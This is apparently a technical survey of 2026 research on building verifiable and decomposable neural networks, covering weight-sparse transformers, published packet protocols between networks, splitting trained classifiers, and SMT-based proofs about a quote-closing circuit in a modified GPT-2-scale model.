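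The circuits are not always this clean. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, and that this is not true of dense models.

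Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser reduces its capability. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it more capable and its circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

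They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models before every attention block and MLP. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. A proof about the sparse model would carry over to the dense one only with a sound bound on the translation error, which these experiments don't provide.

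### An interface published before training

*Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) starts with the contract, a protocol that specifies a packet (a short list of numbers that one network passes to another) and what the packet has to mean. Separate developers can then train producer and consumer networks without seeing each other's models.

Let *s*(*u*) be the state that a producer should report for input *u*, and let $Z_s$ be the set of valid packets for state *s*. The consumer also receives some further input *c* and should output *F*(*s*, *c*). If *P* is the producer and *C* the consumer, the two contracts are

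$$P(u)\in Z_{s(u)}\ \text{ for every } u,\qquad C(z,c)=F(s,c)\ \text{ for every } s,\ z\in Z_s \text{ and } c.$$

The sequential rule, with $Z_s$ as the middle statement, implies that *C*(*P*(*u*), *c*) = *F*(*s*(*u*), *c*) for any producer *P* and consumer *C* that meet their contracts. This holds even if nobody has tested the two together.

Training encourages the networks to meet these contracts but does not guarantee that they will. In the basic version, Bagheri adds a term to the training loss that rewards packets when a fixed public readout recovers the right state from them. He then tests the result by putting one network's packet into another without adjustment.

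Eight small networks all solved a retrieval task with 100% accuracy. Four had been trained with the extra term, which gave the packet a shared meaning, and four only on the task. Exchanging packets between networks left accuracy at 100% in the first group but reduced it to 36% in the second, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate on a task and still be unable to use each other's packets.

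In another test, the producer computes (*s* + *r*₁) mod 4, and the consumer has to add a number *r*₂ that the producer never sees. The producer can't send the answer, because without *r*₂ all four answers are equally likely. Bagheri scored the exchanges on a scale where 0 means the consumer did no better than on a corrupted example and 1 means it did as well as with its own packet. Over 2,450 pairs of networks, the average score was 0.84 with correct packets and 0.05 with corrupted ones.

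Image networks gave mixed results. When a ConvNeXt received packets from a ResNet, its score fell from 0.48 to 0.36. In the other direction, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.47. In a separate study, ten ConvNeXts trained after the protocol was fixed exchanged packets with ten older ResNets. On average, scores fell about 0.02 short of an ideal reference in both directions, within the limit of 0.03 set in advance. Bagheri notes that he amended the study's plan after looking at one pair of models, and that the limit came from an earlier tolerance, not a practical requirement.

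Bagheri doesn't claim that any network fully meets the consumer contract. The contract covers every packet in $Z_s$, but the tests cover only packets that the trained producers emitted. When he replaced natural packets with standard ones that had the same intended meaning, accuracy on a retrieval task fell from 100% to 94%. He doesn't count this as a violation, because nobody had shown that the standard packets were valid. But without a usable test for membership in $Z_s$, a prover can't verify either contract.

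### Splitting a finished classifier

A designer might also hope that ordinary training produces separable parts without any restriction. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define when a trained classifier can be split. They make one component per class from a copy of the network, remove units from each copy, and choose the class whose component gives the highest score. The split has to meet three conditions:

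- On inputs near the boundary between two classes, the combined components disagree with the original at a rate of at most *ε*.
- For any two components, the number of units they share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses, is at most *γ*.
- Every component leaves out at least a fraction *η* of the units.

In the experiments, *ε* is 0.1, *γ* is 0.5 and *η* is 0.3. Lee and colleagues count an input as near a boundary if the gap between its two highest scores is among the smallest 20%. They train a mask for each component, with the network's weights fixed, to find which units to keep.

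| Network and task | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 14 text topics | 0.05 | 0.36 | Yes |
| BERT-small, 4 news topics | 0.21 | 0.40 | No |
| ResNet-34, images | Above 0.1 | Within limit | No |
| DeiT-small, images | Above 0.1 | Within limit | No |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can largely be decomposed and that vision models are hard to decompose. The evidence is weak, because the only language model they tested failed on one of its two tasks. The vision models also did a different task, so the experiments don't show whether architecture causes the difference.

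Both kinds of condition are necessary. An ordinary pruning method called Wanda reached a disagreement of only 0.01 on the 14 topics, but its components shared 99% of their units. The overlap limit is easy to meet, however, because each component in the successful split keeps half of the units, and two random halves have an overlap of about 0.33. The largest measured overlap, 0.36, means that two components share about 53% of their units, slightly more than random halves would. The overlap score alone is therefore not evidence that the components do different jobs.

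The components don't share a residual stream either. Each is a complete network that takes the input directly, and they interact only when their final scores are compared. This removes interference, but running 14 half-size copies takes seven times as many of these units as the original. The paper's introduction presents faster verification as a benefit of splitting, but its evaluation contains no verification experiment, and its conclusion leaves verifying the components separately to future work.

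### What each design enforces

The table separates properties that hold whatever the training produces from those that training only makes more likely.

| Design | Holds by construction | Encouraged by training | Only tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | Each module writes only to its own block and reads only selected variables | Useful variables and correct results | The meaning of a variable, unless somebody proves it | Many stream dimensions |
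| Sparse weights | Number of nonzero weights in each matrix | Small circuits and channels with one meaning | Whether a circuit explains the behaviour | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Published protocol | Packet format, and no path around the packet | Packets with the agreed meaning | Whether consumers handle other producers' packets | Labels for the packet's meaning, and sometimes lower accuracy |
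| Split classifier | No exchange between components before the final scores | Agreement with the original near class boundaries | Agreement on sampled inputs | One partial copy per class |

C-RASP programs fit none of these rows, because a checker proves what they compute, but they are not trained networks.

### Information outside the declared interface

One objection to all these designs is that a network may send information that the declared interface doesn't cover. How much it can send depends on the format. A variable with 16 possible values carries at most four bits at each position. A packet of four 32-bit numbers can carry 128 bits, although a state with four possible values needs only two. In a sparse network, the strength of a channel can also carry information, as it does for the bracket count.

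Bagheri's experiments show that trained networks do use this extra room. In one, the networks had to remember four facts, but the protocol fixed the meaning of only three. When networks exchanged packets, they recovered those three with 95% accuracy and the fourth with 26%, about the level of guessing. Yet each network could recover all four facts from its own packets, so the fourth was passing through the interface in a private code that other networks couldn't read.

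Consumers can also depend on parts of a packet that don't affect the public readout. If the readout depends only on the first of two numbers, the packets (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same declared meaning, but a consumer may treat them differently. In a memory task, Bagheri removed the part of each packet that the readout could not detect. The consumers' average squared error rose from 0.0085 to 0.0153, and to 0.0266 when he randomised that part instead. Swapping it between natural packets with the same meaning made almost no difference, so tests with natural packets alone would not have revealed the problem.

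Hidden information can't break a consumer contract proved for every valid packet. If *C*(*z*, *c*) equals *F*(*s*, *c*) for all *z* in $Z_s$, anything in *z* besides *s* has no effect on the consumer's output. But the contract protects only the outputs it covers. In the password example, the MLP could block the answer correctly while another module reads a hidden copy of the password and reveals it in a later reply. The whole network's specification has to rule this out.

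A designer could also remove the hidden information by replacing each packet with one standard packet for its state before the consumer reads it. The consumer then receives only the declared state, and the prover has to check the consumer on only one packet per state, combined with every other input it is permitted to receive. The 94% accuracy with standard packets suggests that consumers trained on natural packets would lose some performance. Training them on standard packets might avoid that, but Bagheri did not test it.

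In a residual network, this replacement works only if hidden information has no other route to later modules. If only one block of the stream is cleaned, a later module can still read hidden information from the other blocks. A producer can also set a declared value incorrectly, for example to "no password" when there is one. The standard packet would carry the same wrong value, so the prover still has to verify the producer.

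## What has been verified in a transformer built for the purpose?

Designers can make a transformer easier to verify by replacing the parts that automatic provers cannot handle. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this to a model the size of GPT-2 small and proves four properties of a circuit that closes quotation marks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes transformer verification as only sparingly addressed, so there is little earlier work to compare this result with.

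Somani argues in an undated essay, *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, that researchers should aim to find the mechanism behind a failure, change it, and certify that the change preserves the desired behaviour on a bounded set of inputs. Somani rejects the goal of proving that a model will never produce harmful output, because no foreseeable method could cover every possible input.

### Four properties of a circuit

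Each task comes with a finite list of prompts *D*, a few candidate tokens, and a reference program *P* that gives the right candidate for each prompt. For quote closing, the candidates are the single and the double quotation mark. The decision *d*(*x*) is the candidate with the highest score, even if some other token scores higher.

A circuit is a set of edges, each of which carries one component's output to another component or to the final scores. Somani runs the circuit with every other edge set to zero and checks four properties:

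1. *Agreement.* *d*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every prompt in *D*.
2. *Invariance.* Two prompts that differ only in content irrelevant to the task get the same decision.
3. *Edge necessity.* For every edge in the circuit, there is a prompt in *D* whose decision changes if we delete that edge alone.
4. *Final-residual robustness.* The decision stays the same if we change every coordinate of the circuit's final stream vector by at most *ε*.

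To prove a property, Somani gives its negation to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. If no values satisfy the negation, the property holds. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample.

The four properties overlap. If the reference program ignores the irrelevant content, as it does for quotes, agreement on the same prompts implies invariance. For a circuit that agrees with *P*, edge necessity is the local minimality that Hadad and colleagues define. Only robustness covers infinitely many cases. Those cases are changes to one internal vector, whereas Hadad and colleagues vary the network's input continuously.

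### From a margin to a radius

If no normalisation follows the last layer, the score of token *t* is $u_t\cdot r+b_t$, where *r* is the final stream vector and $u_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed. Let $t^*$ be the circuit's choice. Its margin over another candidate *t* is

$$m_t=(u_{t^*}-u_t)\cdot r+b_{t^*}-b_t.$$

Adding *η* to the stream changes this margin by $(u_{t^*}-u_t)\cdot\eta$. If no coordinate of *η* is larger than *ε* in size, the most harmful choice sets every coordinate to *ε* or −*ε*, with the sign that lowers the margin. The margin then falls by *ε* times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $u_{t^*}-u_t$, written $\lVert u_{t^*}-u_t\rVert_1$. The decision therefore survives every change smaller than

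$$\rho(x)=\min_{t\neq t^*}\frac{m_t}{\lVert u_{t^*}-u_t\rVert_1}.$$

For example, suppose the difference vector is (0.6, −0.4) and the margin is 0.3. The radius is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.3. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3 reduces the margin by 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.3 and produces a tie, so the radius is exact.

### Parts that a solver can handle

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact verifiers don't yet scale to transformers the size of BERT, an early language model. Somani replaced four parts of the standard transformer design.

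| Standard part | Obstacle | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exponentials | Sparsemax |
| GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2's MLPs | Curved, so no finite set of straight pieces describes it exactly | LeakyReLU |
| Layer normalisation | Division by a quantity that depends on the whole vector | A fixed scale |
| Query and key scores | Products of two unknown quantities | A program that selects positions |

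LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. Once the solver has determined the sign of the input, the function is multiplication by a constant.

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold *τ* from every attention score and sets negative results to zero, with *τ* chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The exact zero also reduces interference, because another module can raise the third score by up to 1.25 without changing any of the weights. With softmax, any change to that score changes all three weights.

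The products are harder to remove because a verifier can't describe the product of two varying factors, such as queries and keys, exactly with linear pieces. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, one of the standard pairs of linear bounds that Huang and colleagues discuss puts their product between −1 and 1. These bounds don't show how the product depends on either number. Huang and colleagues choose better bounds to suit the property being proved, but some error remains.

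*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) had already combined sparsemax with layer normalisation that omits the division. Its encoding of a small lane-departure warning transformer was exact but still contained quadratic terms. Somani ran into the same obstacle with a GPT-2-scale model that used sparsemax and LeakyReLU. The model trained stably, but encoding its circuits directly was intractable.

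### Removing the normalisations

Because normalisation couples all the modules, Somani first replaced it with BandNorm, a piecewise-linear operation that keeps the sums of the positive and negative entries each within set limits. BandNorm raised the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, from 3.134 for an ordinary GPT-2-scale model to 3.318. Replacing only softmax with sparsemax gave a loss of 3.197.

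Removing normalisation from a trained model worked better. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replace the varying divisor in each normalisation with its average. They do this one normalisation at a time and fine-tune the model after each replacement, since removing all the normalisations at once destroys the model's performance. An additional term in the training loss keeps the stream vectors at different positions similar in scale.

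Somani's model had 25 normalisations, two in each of the 12 layers and one before the final scores. Removing all of them raised the loss by 0.0087, which increased perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by less than 1%. The run used about 1.3 billion tokens. The fixed divisors ranged from about 0.03 in early layers to 0.30 near the output, so one value for the whole network would have been badly wrong in some places. Division by a constant is linear, so Somani could merge each divisor into the next weight matrix.

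A model can have a small average loss and still fail badly on some inputs. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 XL, its average loss on one collection of texts rose from 2.4 to 130, while the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. They attribute the jump in the average to a few sequences on which the altered model was extremely overconfident.

Removing normalisation helps a modular proof mainly at the output, where the correct token's score becomes an exact sum of one term per module. In the original GPT-2 small, the usual estimate of a head's direct contribution to that score was off by about half the size of the contribution on average, while without normalisation the error was zero.

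### Heads that run a program

Somani's remaining change is to replace the heads in the circuit with program heads. A program head selects positions with a short rule that combines conditions on token identities and positions using "and", "or" and "not". For example, it might attend to the most recent quotation mark. It keeps a value matrix and an output matrix, so it still copies information from the selected positions into the stream. Once the prompt is fixed, the attention weights are known constants, which eliminates the products of unknowns.

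This also simplifies the head's contract. In GPT-2 small, an ordinary head reads up to 192 dimensions of the stream at each position, but a program head reads only the 64 for its values. Other modules can still change what the head copies, but they can't change its attention pattern, because the rule that sets the pattern depends only on the text.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replace heads in ordinary language models with programs that a language model writes. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on average in the best case. Their programs are meant to approximate attention patterns across many texts, whereas Somani requires a program to preserve the decision on every prompt in a short list. Somani doesn't require the attention patterns to match, because different patterns can lead to the same decision.

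### Two small models

The first proofs used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, trained to close quotation marks and to choose between square and curly closing brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs. In the May 2026 version, the quote circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit had six, and both passed all four checks.

Somani acknowledges that running all 128 inputs would settle agreement without a solver. The solver is more useful for robustness, but BandNorm made robustness harder to prove. In a retrained model, exactly half of the inputs in each task lay close to a boundary between two of BandNorm's straight pieces. The verifier couldn't track the computation across the boundary, so it couldn't prove robustness, even though Somani found no change within the tested radii that altered a decision. The verifier proved robustness directly for a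 matching model without normalisation.

Somani also tested a weaker method for circuits that a solver can't encode. It fits a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to the circuit's decisions and compares a candidate program with the surrogate. If the program matches the surrogate exactly, the surrogate matches the circuit, and the circuit matches the full model, all on the same inputs, then the program matches the full model on those inputs. For one quote-tracking circuit, a program matched every example in the original dataset, but the solver found a three-token counterexample, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program chose a double quote and the circuit chose a single one. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved agreement on the whole bounded domain.

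### How retraining bypassed the program

Installing a program changes what later modules receive, so the network needs some retraining. In the small models, ordinary retraining on the task could restore correct answers by giving the network another way to do the task, so that removing the program no longer changed the output.

The training objective doesn't prevent this. Suppose the program head should write 1 along a direction for a double quote but initially writes only 0.2. Training can increase that head's output, or it can make another head write the missing 0.8. Both give the same answers and so the same loss. If the other head eventually writes 1 on its own, the program head can write any small value without affecting the decision.

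Somani then penalised networks that still worked after losing a single program head, but the mechanism could move to a new head. A stronger version removed the program heads singly and together during training, and required the circuit to work alone. Even then, extracting the circuit again sometimes revealed a new path, and another round of training was needed. The final small circuits passed all four checks and contained no learned query-key products.

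For the GPT-2-scale model, Somani trained only the program heads' value and output matrices and froze every other parameter. Call the trained matrices *θ* and the frozen parameters *φ*, and let $L_H$ be the operation that sets everything the program heads write to zero. Once those writes are zero, *θ* has no effect on the rest of the computation. So for any values of *θ* before and after training,

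$$L_H(M_{\varphi,\theta_{\text{before}}})(x)=L_H(M_{\varphi,\theta_{\text{after}}})(x)\qquad\text{for every input } x.$$

Training therefore can't create a new bypass. If the network couldn't close a quotation mark without the program heads before training, it can't do so afterwards. This holds for every text, not just the prompts in the list.

An existing bypass survives for the same reason. If other heads could already close the quotation mark, freezing their parameters preserves that ability. To look for such a bypass, a researcher has to run the full network with the program heads' output set to zero. Somani writes that formal search will find a counterexample if a bypass exists, but a solver given only the extracted circuit can't find a bypass that runs through the deleted edges.

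### The quote circuit at GPT-2 scale

Somani originally tried to show that circuits selected on one set of prompts would also be exact on new ones. Somani tested on each fresh set only once, after fixing the circuit and program. Several bracket circuits failed on a single prompt, so before the last round Somani changed the selection rule to favour circuits with the largest worst-case margin. In that round the quote circuit failed on one prompt, and the protocol ended.

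Somani then combined the 1,280 development and test prompts from the last round into one fixed list and used it for everything that followed, including the programs, training the program heads, re-extracting the circuit and the proofs. The guarantee therefore covers only prompts that Somani used to build the circuit.

The verifier handles each prompt as follows:

1. The program rule selects the positions, which fixes the attention weights.
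2. The verifier computes the input to each LeakyReLU as an exact fraction, and its sign determines which multiplication applies.
3. It computes the candidate scores exactly and compares the decision with the reference program.
4. It repeats the computation with each edge deleted, compares prompts that should get the same decision, and calculates the radius from the margin.

The resulting circuit has three edges and passed all four checks on all 1,280 prompts. The smallest radius was 0.01515. Verification took 66.61 seconds. About 16 of those seconds were spent combining weight matrices in advance, and the rest were spent on the individual prompts.

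Once the prompt was fixed, the solver had nothing left to search for, because agreement, invariance and edge necessity became comparisons between exact numbers and robustness followed from a formula. The proof is therefore close to running the circuit on every prompt, but with exact fractions and a proven margin. Covering all texts of some general form would take a different proof, because the verifier would have to treat the tokens as unknowns again.

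### The bracket task needed every head

At the same scale, Somani found an exact circuit for choosing between two closing brackets only by keeping all 144 attention heads. The task looks similar to choosing between two quotation marks, for which the small model needed only six edges. A circuit that includes every head doesn't identify a module, so there is no small part to replace with a program.

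This result doesn't rule out a smaller exact circuit. Removing one component at a time can miss a set that could be removed together, and Somani's search tried only some of the possible circuits. Exactness is also a strict requirement, since a circuit fails whether it gets one prompt wrong or hundreds. The failures on single prompts suggest that smaller circuits came close.

Somani proposes fine-tuning that moves behaviour spread over many heads into a declared module while preserving an exact statement about the network without that module. Nobody knows yet whether fine-tuning can do this without making the network worse. Training that can move a behaviour into a module can presumably also move it elsewhere.

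### From the circuit back to the network

The proved circuit is part of a modified GPT-2 that has program heads and no normalisation, so the proof does not cover the original model. The correctness check also leaves out most of the vocabulary. If the double quote scores 5, the single quote 3 and a comma 9, the circuit's decision counts as correct even though the comma has the highest score.

The largest gap is between the circuit and the modified network that contains it. In the full network, the deleted edges carry real values again. Let *r*(*x*) be the circuit's final stream vector and *r*(*x*) + *δ*(*x*) the full network's. The difference *δ* includes what the other modules write and also any change in what the circuit's own modules write, because they now read a different stream. The following condition comes from the linear output step and is not a theorem in the paper. The full network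 makes the same decision as the circuit if, for every other candidate *t*,

$$m_t(x)+(u_{t^*}-u_t)\cdot\delta(x)>0.$$

If the circuit scores the double quote 0.8 higher than the single quote and the rest of the network shifts that difference by −1, the full network scores the single quote higher, even though every proof about the circuit remains valid. If a prover can show that the shift is never below −0.7, the full network also scores the double quote higher.

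The radius gives a simpler but stricter test, which requires every coordinate of *δ* to be smaller than *ρ*(*x*). With a smallest radius of 0.01515, this test is unlikely to work for every prompt. The fixed divisors near the output were around 0.30, so coordinates of the full stream typically varied by about twenty times that radius. The margin condition is more promising because it concerns only the part of *δ* that affects the choice between candidates.

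For the 1,280 listed prompts, a researcher could check the margin condition by running the full network with a bound on the rounding error. For a larger or continuous set of inputs, the prover would need a contract that guarantees a lower limit on the combined shift from all the modules outside the circuit. The frozen parameters fix what the rest of the network does when the program heads write nothing, but later modules can respond to what those heads write, so the prover has to establish the limit with the heads active.

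All the proofs also apply to the model computed in exact fractions, while the deployed model uses rounded arithmetic. Somani, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author and acknowledges that a language model helped draft it. Others can rerun the checks using the released code, prompt hashes and records for each input. They can also rerun the extraction of the circuit, which the solver does not verify.
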